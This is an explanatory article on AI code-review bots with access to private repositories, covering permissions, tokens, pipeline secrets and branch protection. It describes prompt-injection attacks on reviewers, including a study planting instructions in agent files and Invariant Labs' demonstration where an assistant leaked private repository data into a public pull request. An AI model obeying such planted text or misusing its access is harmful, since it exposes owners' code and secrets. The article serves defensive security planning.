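# AI code-review bots with access to private repositories: permissions, identity and the CI/CD trust boundary

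## How an AI reviewer is connected to a private repository

An AI code reviewer, or AI reviewer, is a tool that uses a language model to examine proposed changes to software, usually by commenting beside the changed lines. Examples include CodeRabbit, GitHub's Copilot code review and Anthropic's Code Review. A change rarely makes sense without the code around it, so a company that wants its private software reviewed gives the tool standing access to the code, and often permission to change it. Most of the security questions about these tools arise because they have this access while their behaviour depends partly on text that other people write.

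### Repositories, pull requests and pipelines

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them, with each recorded change called a commit. Companies usually keep their repositories on a source host, a service such as GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket that stores the code and controls who may read or change it. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people and programs the owner has authorized can access a private one.

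Developers seldom edit the main version of the code directly. They commit changes to a branch, a separate line of work, and then open a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request) to propose those changes for review. The pull request has a title, a description, a comment thread and a line-by-line view of the differences. If the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges it, and the source host adds the branch's changes to the main version. A person without permission to create branches can copy the whole repository to their own account, creating a fork, and open a pull request from there. Strangers contribute to public projects this way.

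Opening a pull request usually also starts a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, the automation that builds, tests and releases software when code changes. GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, follows workflow files stored in the repository. Each job in the pipeline executes on a runner, typically a temporary machine that the source host provides, though a company can supply its own. Jobs often need passwords or keys, for instance to publish a release. The repository's owner stores these with the source host as pipeline secrets, and the host supplies them to the jobs. A runner may therefore hold a full copy of the private code and several working credentials at the same time.

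An AI reviewer starts work when a pull request opens. The model writes requests to read files or run commands, and an ordinary program carries them out using its own credentials and sends the results back. The code therefore reaches both the machine where that program runs and the data centre where the model runs. The two often belong to different companies.

Take a developer who opens a pull request that changes how a product handles logins. What happens next depends on who runs the reviewer.

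### An app that an outside vendor hosts

Here the company has installed the vendor's GitHub App, an integration with its own identity. An account owner installs the app on chosen repositories with a fixed set of permissions. When the login change arrives, GitHub automatically notifies the vendor's servers through a webhook. The AI Engineer's *How CodeRabbit Actually Works*, a newsletter article, describes the next steps at one vendor. A small service checks the customer's subscription and queues the job. A second service then clones (copies) the repository into a microVM, a virtual machine that exists only for this review.

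CodeRabbit clones the full repository, not just the changed files, according to its *The System Behind Every Review Comment*. It runs more than 50 conventional code checkers on the clone, along with several AI agents that search the rest of the code for context. It posts the findings as comments on the pull request and reviews again whenever the developer adds a commit.

Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service built the same way. Several agents run in parallel on Anthropic's machines, each examining the change and the surrounding code for a different class of problem. A further step checks their findings against how the code behaves, to filter out false positives. The service then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

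The reviewer's credential is an installation token, which is short-lived and covers one installation of the app. The vendor obtains it with the app's private key, a signing key that the customer never holds and that can be used to access every account where the app is installed. The customer controls which repositories the app can access and whether to accept its permissions, which can go well beyond what reviewing requires. Anthropic's reviewer needs to read code and write check results and comments, but installing the app grants a broader set of permissions shared with other Claude features.

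The code goes to the vendor's cloud. If the vendor rents its models from another company, it passes parts of the code on to that company. CodeRabbit says that each review runs in a new sandbox, with no long-lived tokens for an intruder to find. This claim concerns isolation between reviews. CodeRabbit also advertises a memory that learns from past feedback and pull requests, so some information about a customer's code outlasts the sandbox.

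### An agent that runs as a job in the customer's pipeline

A company can instead run the reviewer on its own runners. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made GitHub Actions component for this. On 2 December, Smith (2026) reported in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* that Anthropic's Claude Security now works with GitHub Actions to look for vulnerabilities in pull requests.

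Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes how to connect Claude to a repository. An administrator installs the Claude GitHub App, stores a key for the Claude service as a pipeline secret and adds a workflow file to the repository. When the developer opens the pull request for the login change, GitHub starts a job on a runner and bills the time to the company. The job first copies the repository onto the runner, then starts the agent and gives it the key. The agent looks through the files and sends what it reads to the model. It posts its findings on the pull request if the workflow permits that; otherwise they stay in the job's log.

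This arrangement uses two credentials. The first gives access to the model, and the model's use is billed through it. It is normally a long-lived API key, but a company can avoid storing one by having the pipeline job exchange an identity token signed by GitHub for temporary access. The second credential gives access to the repository. Unless the company supplies its own token, the agent acts as the Claude GitHub App. The alternative is the job token, a temporary credential that GitHub issues to a single pipeline job.

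When an AI reviewer acts through an app, the workflow file lists the job's permissions but not the app's, so anyone checking what the reviewer can do has to look at both. Anthropic's example workflow for reviews gives the job only read access to code, pull requests and issues, plus the right to request an identity token, which the component needs to authenticate as the app. Claude can still comment on the pull request because it posts as the app, which has write access.

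Even when the job runs on a company's own runner, the agent by default sends what it reads, including code, directly to Anthropic. The company can instead route the requests through its own account at Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which at least puts the traffic under a contract and controls it may already have.

### A reviewer that the source host runs

GitHub sells its own reviewer, Copilot code review, which customers can use without installing a third-party app or creating a key. Once an administrator turns it on, a developer can pick Copilot from the list of reviewers, or a rule can request the review automatically.

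Copilot code review has run its tools on GitHub Actions since March, when GitHub announced the change in *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). By default, they run on a runner that GitHub provides, where the reviewer analyses the entire repository for context, according to GitHub's documentation. At the default effort level, three models review the change and another combines their findings, according to GitHub's 6 November update, *Copilot code review* (2026).

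GitHub already stores the code and decides who may read it, so it can arrange the reviewer's access itself. The customer therefore has no model key to leak, and controls the reviewer mainly through settings. Enterprise administrators can turn reviews off everywhere, organisation administrators choose the runners, and repository administrators decide whether reviews use custom instructions and outside tools.

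The repository stays with GitHub, but the review still sends code to models. The settings page where an organisation enables models governs only Copilot's chat, and GitHub warns that reviews may use models not enabled there. The reviewer can also query other systems, such as an issue tracker or internal documentation, through connectors called MCP servers. Two are on by default, one for GitHub itself and one that operates a web browser.

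Since July 2026, the reviewer has run behind a firewall that restricts its network access, but GitHub does not support that firewall on machines the customer supplies. Customers who use their own machines have to set their own limits and leave open the addresses GitHub lists, including GitHub's own Copilot service, so the review still needs an outside connection.

### How many teams use them

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, published in March 2026, reported that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. Usage had grown tenfold since the launch in April 2025, and more than 12,000 organisations had Copilot review every pull request automatically.

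Counts from public data are much lower. *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026) used an archive of public GitHub activity and found about 92,000 Copilot reviews in the 30 days to 10 March. CodeRabbit led with about 180,000. AI tools accounted for over 60% of all reviews by bots, up from roughly 20% at the start of 2025. GitHub's total of 60 million Copilot reviews in eleven months averages more than five million a month, about sixty times the public count. That total may include reviews that developers run in their editors, and the archive may miss some reviews. The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that Copilot does most of its reviews in private repositories, where outsiders can't count them.

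The best figures for agents that run in the customer's pipeline come from *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on such agents. A GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's component, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini. These figures again describe public code, and they include workflows that do jobs other than code review, since the same components can fix bugs or answer questions.

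AI agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026, about 110 million, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual statistics (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

An AI reviewer may be reviewing code that another model wrote, although public data up to April 2026 suggests this was still the exception. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. This is a low estimate because it excludes reviews without a recognisable signature. The median wait for a review was 1.2 minutes when one AI product reviewed another's work and 4.7 minutes when the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

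### Where outside text meets authority

A trust boundary is the point where data or requests from a less trusted party reach a component with more authority, such as where a web form passes visitors' input to a company database. For AI reviewers, the characteristic attack across this boundary is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attack is possible because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material for review as one run of text, and can tell them apart only by formatting and its training.

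Most strangers can't open pull requests in a private repository, but text they wrote can still get into it. A customer's bug report can end up in an issue that the pull request links to, and Copilot reads linked issues. Adding a third-party library also adds the comments in its code. A contractor, or someone with a stolen employee account, can write whatever they like.

Where hostile instructions are placed affects whether a model follows them. Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows in temporary repositories and put the same instructions either in the pull request's description or in an agent instruction file, a repository file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that an AI tool loads as guidance from the repository's owner. At least one file attack succeeded against seven of the nine models tested. In ten of fourteen comparisons across those seven models, the attack worked from the file but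 not from the description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted neither. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact scores are probably out of date. The underlying problem is harder to fix through training, because a model has little evidence that a file labelled as the owner's guidance is anything else.

A vendor's app relies on an installation token for its access to the repository. During a review, its agents read the pull request inside the vendor's sandbox, so text from outsiders can reach a system that has that access. Anthropic's service also looks for a REVIEW.md file and gives its contents to every agent as the highest-priority instructions. Anyone who can change the copy that the service loads can decide what the reviewer overlooks.

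In the customer's own pipeline, the AI reviewer works on the runner, which also has access to the model key and the repository credential. The job usually starts by copying the pull request's version of the files, including instruction files, onto that machine. Anthropic's component will not start for a bot or for a user without write access to the repository unless the customer makes an exception. On public repositories, GitHub withholds pipeline secrets from jobs that a fork's pull request starts. These checks concern the person who triggers the job, so they don't stop untrusted text that an employee pastes into a pull request, such as a stranger's bug report.

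When Copilot reviews a pull request, it loads custom instructions, agent instructions and skills (packaged task guides) from the branch with the proposed changes. GitHub designed it this way so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author of a pull request write instructions for its reviewer. Since November 2026, GitHub's API has shown which instructions, skills and MCP servers Copilot reported as sources for each comment. This helps explain a strange comment, but it is less useful against an instruction to ignore a flaw, because then there is no comment to look up.

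## What read access exposes

An AI reviewer can read whatever its credential gives it access to on the source host. On GitHub, several separate permissions determine that access. A new app starts with none of them, so its developer has to request each one.

An installation token carries the app's permissions, and GitHub does not check them against those of the person who opened the pull request. A contractor with access to one repository may therefore have a pull request reviewed by a bot that can read forty. Whether the bot's comments reveal anything about the other thirty-nine depends on the vendor's software and the model.

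### What each permission covers

| Read permission | What an app can read with it |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | The changed lines, commits and comments of every pull request in the repository |
| Contents | Every file on every branch, with its full history |
| Issues | Issues, their comments and a timeline of events |
| Actions | Pipeline runs and their logs |
| Members | The organisation's member list |
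| Secrets | The names and dates of pipeline secrets, but not their values |

An app needs only the permission for pull requests to read the lines a pull request changes. GitHub lists up to 3,000 changed files, with the changed lines in each and a few unchanged lines on either side. An app with this permission alone could see a new password check but not the function it calls, unless the same pull request changed that function. The permission also covers pull requests merged years ago. If developers make all their changes through pull requests, the old ones together contain most of the code.

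With read access to contents, an app can clone the repository. A normal Git clone includes the earlier versions of every file, so a customer list that someone committed and deleted the next day is still in it. A vendor can choose to copy only the latest version, but the permission allows it to copy the full history.

Besides bug reports, issues often contain companies' discussions of unfixed security flaws and problems at named customers. According to an older GitHub permissions list, an app with read access to issues can also fetch all the comments on them. Any app with access to a repository automatically gets basic metadata about it.

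An employee who can read a repository can also download its pipeline logs, but according to GitHub's *Workflow runs*, an app needs the Actions permission to do so. GitHub's newer, fine-grained personal tokens also keep access to code and logs separate. An older "classic" personal token has one broad scope for private repositories, which covers both. Some customers of Bito, another review vendor, connect with classic tokens, and Bito's *FAQs* recommend an expiry date at least a year away so that reviews don't stop. Anyone who stole such a token could use it until it expired.

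An organization's member list would help someone plan a phishing campaign, even though it contains no code. An app can filter the list by role to find administrators, and according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organization members*, the list sometimes includes people who have hidden their membership. Bito asks for permission to read the list to give its reviews better context, but a review bot can comment on code without it because the pull request already shows who wrote it.

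### Keys that a reviewer can read

Read access does not reveal the passwords and keys that a company stores as pipeline secrets. Even an app with the Secrets permission gets only the secrets' names and dates from GitHub's API. Pipeline jobs receive the values if their workflow files reference them, so a reviewer that runs as a pipeline job can receive them too.

Keys that developers have written into the code have no such protection. Internal repositories are roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain them, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. GitGuardian sells tools that find these keys, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, but a higher rate in internal repositories is plausible because people take less care when they expect no outsider to look. GitGuardian also traces about 28% of incidents to places entirely outside repositories, such as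 Slack and Jira, so connecting a review bot to an issue tracker can give it access to more keys.

Old keys often still work. GitGuardian tracked valid keys it had found in public repositories in 2022, and 64% still worked four years later. Companies put off replacing a key because the change may break whatever depends on it. They probably replace keys in private repositories no sooner, since they have even less reason to act when nobody has seen a key leak.

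Deleting the key from the current code doesn't help, because the clone includes the earlier version that contains it. Rewriting the history helps only partly. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the old commits may survive in clones, forks, cached pages on GitHub and pull requests that refer to them. The dependable remedy is to revoke the key at the service that issued it.

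Pipeline logs can contain keys too. GitHub blanks out stored secrets when a job prints them, but its *Secrets* warns that this is not guaranteed. A program may print a key in an altered form that the filter does not recognise, and the runner can hide only the secrets that the current job uses. A reviewer that explains failed builds needs the logs, but if the company only wants comments on code, it can avoid this exposure by choosing a reviewer that doesn't request the Actions permission.

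### Where copies of the code go

Once the review bot has fetched the code, GitHub's permissions no longer apply to that copy. The vendor may delete its working clone along with the review sandbox, as CodeRabbit does, but other copies can last longer.

A vendor may also keep a search index or a cache so that the next review can find related code without rereading the whole repository. The index is useful only if it is kept after the review ends, so a vendor that promises to delete the clone may still keep the index.

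An outside model provider may log the code it receives and handle those logs under its own terms. The vendor's hosting and error-monitoring services may also receive parts of the code. Contracts call companies that handle the customer's data on the vendor's behalf subprocessors. Review comments, which often quote code, stay on the source host and may go out in notification emails.

Vendors' public statements cover only parts of this chain. Bito says it never stores customers' code and does not train models on it. Those statements don't name the model provider or any other subprocessor, so a customer can't tell from them whether another company keeps the code Bito sends on.

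In *What the Vercel breach means for enterprise code security*, a post on CodeRabbit's blog, Khehra (2026) lists "zero data retention after review completion" among the features for Enterprise customers. Khehra also says that CodeRabbit encrypts stored code with a separate key for each customer and that its employees cannot read it. These statements could both be true if, for example, only customers on other plans have code in storage, but a buyer should ask which applies to their plan.

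Khehra's post does not mention training, but it advises buyers to ask every vendor, including CodeRabbit, how long it keeps code, who its subprocessors are and how much notice customers get before it adds one. A buyer should also ask whether the answers about code also cover indexes, memories and the model provider's logs. Enterprise customers can run CodeRabbit on their own infrastructure, which keeps the clone in-house, but if the model runs elsewhere, the code it needs still leaves the customer's infrastructure.

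### Is a read-only reviewer safe?

Treating a read-only reviewer as low-risk assumes that it cannot change the code, that nothing it reads would help anyone else change the code, that its findings reach only people who could already read the code, and that it does only what its operator asks. If all four assumptions hold, the worst outcome is a bad review.

The reviewer cannot change the code, as long as the source host enforces the permissions. But reviewers need some way to write to pull requests to post comments, so few are strictly read-only. "Read-only" usually describes only their access to the code.

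What a review bot reads can help an attacker if the repository's history contains a working key. Someone who obtains a deployment key through the bot may be able to change the production system without touching the repository. A company can remove much of this risk by finding and revoking such keys. The code would still be confidential, though, and an attacker who read it would still learn where to look for flaws.

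The reviewer's comments can also expose findings to people who could not already read the code, since everyone who can read a pull request sees the comments on it, and some of them may not have access to everything the reviewer can read. Data may also leave by other routes. Loading an image or calling a web address can send it to an attacker, as Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, and so can a link that a user clicks. CodeRabbit's sandboxes can reach the public internet when a tool requires it, but not the company's internal services.

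The security company PromptArmor demonstrated a leak of this kind in Google's coding tool Antigravity (Willison, *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, 2025). Text on a web page led the model to collect credentials and code from the developer's workspace and send them out through a browser. Copilot's reviewer also has a browser connector by default, which is one reason its firewall matters.

The weakest assumption is that the reviewer does only what its operator asks, because prompt injection can make it follow an outsider's instructions instead. Willison, who coined the term, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker needs all three: data to steal, a way to direct the agent and a way to get the data out.

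An AI reviewer with read-only access to code can easily meet all of these conditions, because it reads private files, reads text that outsiders may have written, and posts comments. Willison doubts that filters can prevent the attacks this allows. Even if a product catches 95% of attacks, as vendors advertise, an attacker can keep rewording the text until one version gets through. He notes that when researchers reported such flaws, vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route for sending data out, rather than by getting the model to ignore the attacker's instructions.

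A read-only reviewer is safe from this kind of theft only if everyone who can see its comments already has access to everything it can read, and it has no other connection through which an attacker could receive data.

### The Invariant Labs demonstration

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how private data can leak when an agent meets all of Willison's conditions. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository and several private ones. The user had connected Claude Desktop, a chat application, to the account through GitHub's MCP server.

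Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained hostile instructions. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the instructions, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a new pull request on the public one. Anyone could read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

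The attacker did not need access to the account or a flaw in GitHub's server. The server did what the user's credential allowed, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each action by default, but many users choose to allow all actions, and an automatic reviewer normally runs with nobody there to confirm them.

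The agent in this test was a general assistant that could open pull requests, not a code reviewer. A reviewer limited to comments could have published the same information in one. The model, Claude 4 Opus, is well behind today's best, and some newer models have resisted the attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tried, so the same text might fail now. But an agent with a more resistant model would still have the same access, and could still leak the information if some other text succeeds.

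In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a partial defence to the server, which scans the agent's requests involving public repositories for passwords and keys. The scan can stop a credential from leaking. It would not have stopped the salary leak in the demonstration, and it would not stop most source code from leaking, because neither looks like a key.

### One reviewer for public and private code

Suppose a company has a public repository for an open-source library and a private one for the server the library connects to. It installs the same AI reviewer on both. The reviewer can read code and comment on pull requests in both repositories, but has no other outward connection. A stranger opens a pull request on the library, with text that steers the reviewer into describing how the server checks passwords. The reviewer posts the description as a public comment.

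The leak stops if each review can read only the repository that contains the pull request, because a review of the library then has no access to the server's code. Removing the bot's permission to edit code would not prevent the leak, and scanning its comments for keys would miss a description in plain English.

Invariant Labs recommends a similar rule of one repository per session. Its product enforces the rule by comparing the repository named in each request with those in earlier requests, but only for the actions that the rule's author has listed. A token limited to a single repository gives stronger protection, because GitHub refuses requests for anything private outside that repository. Avrea's *GitHub App Permissions* describes such tokens for an app that manages pipeline runs, and Khehra says each CodeRabbit sandbox has one for the repository under review.

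The limit also has to cover the reviewer's memory and search index. If the reviewer learns from feedback on the private server and uses it when reviewing the library, private information can reach a public comment without any new request to GitHub. A company that doesn't want to rely on the vendor for this can install the app only on its private repositories and use a separate product for the public ones. If a contractor can open one private repository and the reviewer can read forty, limiting each review to a single repository also helps protect the other thirty-nine from the contractor.

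The drawback is that the reviewer can no longer see how the repositories fit together. If an honest contributor renames a field in the library's requests, the reviewer can check every use of it in the library but can't read the server code, which still uses the old name. The company's tests or an employee who knows both projects must catch the mistake.

Invariant Labs objects that token limits are often rigid and restrict what an agent can do. This is a serious drawback for an assistant that a developer uses across several projects in one session. It matters less for a review bot, because each review starts from one pull request and much of the relevant code is usually in the same repository. A company that splits one product across many small repositories loses the most. It could run a separate cross-repository review whose only outward connection is to post findings where only employees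 with access to all the code can see them. An employee can then decide what to repeat in public.

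## What write access allows

Besides leaking code, someone who controls a review bot with write access can alter the product, the files customers download, or the comments and test results that developers rely on when deciding what to merge. GitHub divides write access, like read access, into separate permissions, and an app can have some without the others.

The possible damage depends partly on how the attacker got in. An attacker who steers the model through prompt injection can make only the requests that the vendor's software allows the model to make, but one who steals an installation token can use every permission the token carries. Customers should therefore plan for a stolen token.

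### Changing code and releases

An AI reviewer needs write access to contents to commit a fix, whether to the pull request's branch or to a new one. According to GitHub's older permissions list, the same access also lets the app create, move and delete branches and tags (named markers, often for versions) and edit releases (the packaged versions that a project offers for download).

The app can also merge pull requests, which requires write access to contents, according to GitHub's API reference. This is easy to miss because a setup table from Qodo, another review vendor, describes the pull requests permission as covering merges.

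A thief who has the token of a review bot on a company's billing software can push a commit containing a back door to any unprotected branch. They can also rewrite the branch's history by pointing it at a different series of commits, which removes recent work from the branch. Developers' own clones usually still contain the missing commits, so the company can restore them once somebody notices.

Amiet (2025) pointed out in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* that CodeRabbit's permissions were enough to replace a project's release files with malware. Projects upload these files separately from the source code, so the swap would not appear in the commit history and could go unnoticed for longer than a change to the code.

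Repository contents also include agent instruction files. A thief who edits one can influence every AI tool that loads it, including tools from other vendors.

### Changing discussions and results

Write access to pull requests lets an app comment beside the changed lines and submit a review. The app can also edit descriptions, delete comments, remove requested reviewers and dismiss reviews. Someone who stole the app's credentials could delete a warning about a security flaw or take the security team off the list of reviewers. They could also approve a pull request, but this helps them only if the repository counts the app's approval toward required reviews.

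This permission does not let an app change code. An app needs write access to contents even to bring a pull request's branch up to date with the main version.

With write access to issues, a review bot can record a problem that the current pull request won't fix. Someone who steals the bot's credentials could close a vulnerability report, or post a phishing link under the name of a bot that employees trust.

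Vendors sometimes request write access to issues so they can post comments, because GitHub treats a general comment on a pull request as an issue comment. OX Security, which sells code scanning, says its summary comment won't appear without this permission. But according to GitHub's older list, an app can also post such comments with only the pull requests permission, and Tenki, a small review vendor, says its reviewer posts summaries that way. A reviewer that only comments on pull requests probably doesn't need write access to issues.

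Commit statuses and checks attach a result to a commit. A status is a short mark such as "pending" or "success", while a check can contain a longer report with notes on individual lines. CodeRabbit (2026) switched from a status to a check in October so developers can see each stage of the review and how long it took. Anthropic's reviewer also publishes a check, but always with a neutral result, so it never blocks a merge.

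A thief with either permission could mark bad code as passing, which might mislead a developer. If the repository requires a passing result to merge, the false result also removes one obstacle to merging the bad code.

### Changing what the pipeline runs

An app with write access to Actions can manage pipeline runs. A review bot might rerun a test that failed because of a network fault. Someone who stole the app's credentials could cancel a security scan. They might also be able to hide the evidence by deleting the run's logs, which GitHub lists among the operations open to apps. The permission lists published by CodeRabbit and Qodo include only read access to Actions.

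Changing the pipeline's definition requires write access to contents and a separate permission called Workflows, which covers the files in the `.github/workflows` directory and has no read-only level. A review bot with both permissions can repair a broken pipeline job, but someone who steals its credentials can write a new job that collects pipeline secrets or publishes altered software.

Without the Workflows permission, an app cannot push changes to workflow files. GitHub rejects the whole push, including any changes to other files, according to CodeRabbit. Aviator, which sells merge automation, warns that its app may also fail to merge a pull request that changes workflow files.

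Withholding permission to edit workflow files protects those files but not everything they run. A workflow often runs the project's test script, which is ordinary code elsewhere in the repository. An attacker with write access to contents can change that script and push it to a new branch. If the pipeline runs on that branch, it executes the changed script with whatever secrets the job receives. Write access to contents also lets an attacker add a version tag, which in many projects triggers the publication of a release.

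### What vendors request

The table compares five products' published permission lists. All five apps can write to pull requests, and they differ mainly in whether they can also write to the code.

| Product | Contents | Pull requests | Issues | Other write access listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Write | Write | Write | Commit statuses, checks, workflows |
| Qodo | Write | Write | Write | Discussions |
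| Anthropic's Claude app | Write | Write | Write | Checks, as part of a broader set |
| Bito | Read | Write | Write | None |
| Tenki Code Reviewer | Read | Write | Not requested | None |

CodeRabbit's list of write permissions has grown. In 2025, Amiet recorded that the app had write access to contents, issues, pull requests and commit statuses. CodeRabbit's *GitHub*, a setup guide from May 2026, gave the same list. By November the list also included checks and workflows. CodeRabbit says reviews never change workflow files, so a customer that uses only reviews grants a Workflows permission it doesn't need.

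*How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) lists the permissions of Qodo Merge Pro, the hosted version of Qodo's reviewer. The list matches the one in Qodo's own documentation, but that documentation covers version 1 of the product. Qodo now has a version 2, so a buyer should check the list that GitHub displays during installation.

Bito's entry describes its app's permissions. Customers who instead connect Bito with a classic personal access token give it more access, because the token's broad scope includes writing to code. The token allows changes to any repository its owner can change, however Bito's software uses it.

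CodeRabbit lists write access to code among its permissions and Tenki does not, although Tenki describes its access as comparable to CodeRabbit's. Tenki also sells pipeline runners, which need much broader access, including the right to administer repositories. It puts the runners in a separate app, so customers who want only reviews never grant those permissions.

Other development tools have expanded their access as they added AI agents. SonarSource, which makes the code checker SonarQube, gave its preconfigured GitHub App only read access to code in version 2026.4. A SonarSource setup page now lists write access, so that an agent can push a branch with its fixes. *New GitHub App permissions for Actions and Workflows*, from the hosting company Vercel, announced that Vercel's app would request write access to workflow files, partly so that Vercel's agent could configure pipelines.

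### Which features need which permission

| Feature | Smallest write permission |
|---|---|
| Comment on changed lines or post a summary | Pull requests |
| Suggest replacement code for a developer to accept | Pull requests |
| Mark a commit as passed or failed | Commit statuses |
| Publish a report with notes on individual lines | Checks |
| Open an issue | Issues |
| Rerun a pipeline job | Actions |
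| Commit a fix to an existing branch | Contents |
| Open a pull request containing a fix | Contents and pull requests |
| Fix a workflow file | Contents and workflows |
| Merge a pull request | Contents |

A reviewer can propose a fix without being able to commit it. On GitHub, a comment can include replacement lines, which a developer with write access can accept with a click. GitHub then commits the change under the developer's name. This works well for a misspelled variable or a missing check, but it is awkward for a fix that spans many files.

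### Does a reviewer need to change code?

Vendors that request write access to repository contents usually want it for larger fixes. Sentry, an error-monitoring company whose AI tools also review code, says in its *GitHub App Write Access FAQ* that its app needs this permission to create the branch for a pull request, as do almost all tools that open pull requests. It also says it does not intend to change a customer's code without a pull request.

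Sentry is right that this feature needs write access to contents, because GitHub has no narrower permission that lets an app create branches for fixes but not push to existing ones. CodeRabbit needs the same access for its Autofix feature, which keeps committing fixes until the pull request is ready to merge.

Review bots don't need write access to code to post comments. Bito and Tenki both review code with read access alone, and Anthropic's app has write access but its reviewer doesn't use it. A customer that wants only comments therefore takes on the risk of write access without any benefit. Sentry's assurance about pull requests describes how it plans to use the permission, but GitHub would not enforce that limit on someone who stole the app's credentials.

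Marking a comment thread as resolved may be an exception. *GitHub Permissions*, by Crocodile, another small vendor of review software, says that GitHub's API requires write access to contents for this, and that Crocodile requests the permission for no other reason. GitHub's documentation doesn't settle whether write access is required, since for one of its two APIs it tells developers to find out by testing which permissions a request needs. Anthropic's reviewer resolves threads automatically, but its app has write access to contents anyway, so it doesn't show whether resolving them requires it.

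Even if Crocodile is right, the feature only saves a developer the one click it takes to resolve the thread, while the permission would let a thief replace the product's source code.

The better argument for a single broad app is that it is simpler to run, because a customer can turn on automatic fixes without asking an administrator to install anything else. Sentry used a separate app for Seer, its AI agent, and plans to retire it now that the main app has the new permission. But a customer that wants Sentry's error reports without its fixes will no longer have a clean way to separate them. Tenki's approach of one app per product is safer and requires only a second installation.

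### Can a customer refuse one permission?

Customers installing a GitHub App cannot untick individual permissions, so they can refuse one only by not installing the app. For this reason, an administrator of the open-source project KubeVirt turned down a user's request for Cursor's app. In the forum thread *Cursor GitHub application requests write access*, the administrator asked why a coding tool needed to write to issues and pull requests.

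Existing customers can decline when a vendor asks for more permissions. GitHub prompts the account owner to approve the request, and the installation keeps its old permissions unless the owner does. Sentry says that its existing features continue to work for customers who decline, but CodeRabbit warns that some features may not work until the customer accepts. A company that installed CodeRabbit in May 2026 could therefore still be using it without write access to workflow files, while a new customer has to grant that access.

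Some vendors let customers choose at installation whether to grant write access. OX Security publishes one app that can write to code and another that can only read it, and a table comparing them. The read-only app still scans pull requests and publishes a check, but it cannot comment on them or open fixes. OX recommends the app with write access. The read-only one would suit a company that wants to block merges when a scan finds a problem and doesn't mind reading the details on OX's site.

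A company can also get an app with narrower permissions by registering it itself. Qodo's customers with a dedicated deployment create their own GitHub App and set its permissions following Qodo's list, and Qodo tells them to contact their account manager before installation if they want adjustments. A reviewer that runs in the customer's pipeline with the job token gives similar control, because the workflow file sets each of that token's permissions individually.

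Vendors can also limit the permissions of the tokens their apps use. Extra CODEOWNERS's *GitHub permissions and webhook events* describes an approval-enforcement tool whose app has write access to commit statuses but omits that permission from the tokens it uses for daily work. Someone who stole one of those tokens could not set a status, but the restriction does not protect against theft of the app's private key, which can be used to create a token with all the app's permissions.

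CodeRabbit takes another approach in Triage, its queue of open pull requests. When an employee clicks to merge one, CodeRabbit sends the action to GitHub under the employee's name. GitHub allows actions sent this way only if both the employee and the app have the necessary permission, so a junior developer can't use the bot to do something they couldn't do themselves. CodeRabbit's automatic rules use the app's own access instead.

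### Branch protection and rulesets

Branch protection limits changes to a branch, even by people or apps with write access. A company can require every change to the main branch to go through a pull request with an approval and passing tests. Unless an administrator allows them, GitHub also blocks deletion of protected branches and force pushes, which rewrite a branch's history.

With these rules in place, the thief with the billing reviewer's token cannot push the back door directly to the main branch. They can still push it to a new branch and open a pull request, but an employee has to approve the pull request. CodeRabbit's rule for automatically merging low-risk changes also waits for the required checks and reviews.

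Rulesets are GitHub's newer system for the same purpose. A single ruleset can cover many repositories and protect tags as well as branches. For private repositories on paid plans, GitHub also offers push rulesets, which can reject changes to chosen files on every branch. A company could use one to keep a reviewer from changing the build scripts that the Workflows permission leaves exposed.

A customer should check who can get around the rules:

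- Under branch protection, repository administrators are exempt by default, though a setting removes the exemption. An administrator can also let chosen people or apps skip the pull request requirement.
- A ruleset has a list of people, teams and apps that may bypass it. If the reviewer is on that list, so is anyone who steals its token.
- An app with write access to administration can change or remove the protection itself. None of the lists published for the five reviewers includes this permission, but OX's broader app and Tenki's runner app both request it.

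A classic personal token can be worse than an app here. If an administrator creates the token, the review bot that uses it has the administrator's exemptions from the rules and can also change them.

Companies often protect only the main branch, so a thief could still rewrite older release branches. Branch protection also doesn't cover release files, which are not part of any branch. GitHub's separate "immutable releases" setting stops anyone from changing a release's files after publication, but a thief could still publish a new release.

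Branch protection acts when someone tries to change the protected branch, and the pipeline may run before then. A changed test script on an unprotected branch can leak a pipeline secret even if nobody approves the pull request.

Protected branches are available on free plans only for public repositories, according to a 2024 copy of GitHub's API documentation published by the open-source project actions-cool. A small company that keeps private code on a free plan would have to rely entirely on the app's permissions to limit what a review bot can do, so one with write access to contents would be a poor choice.

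### GitLab and Bitbucket

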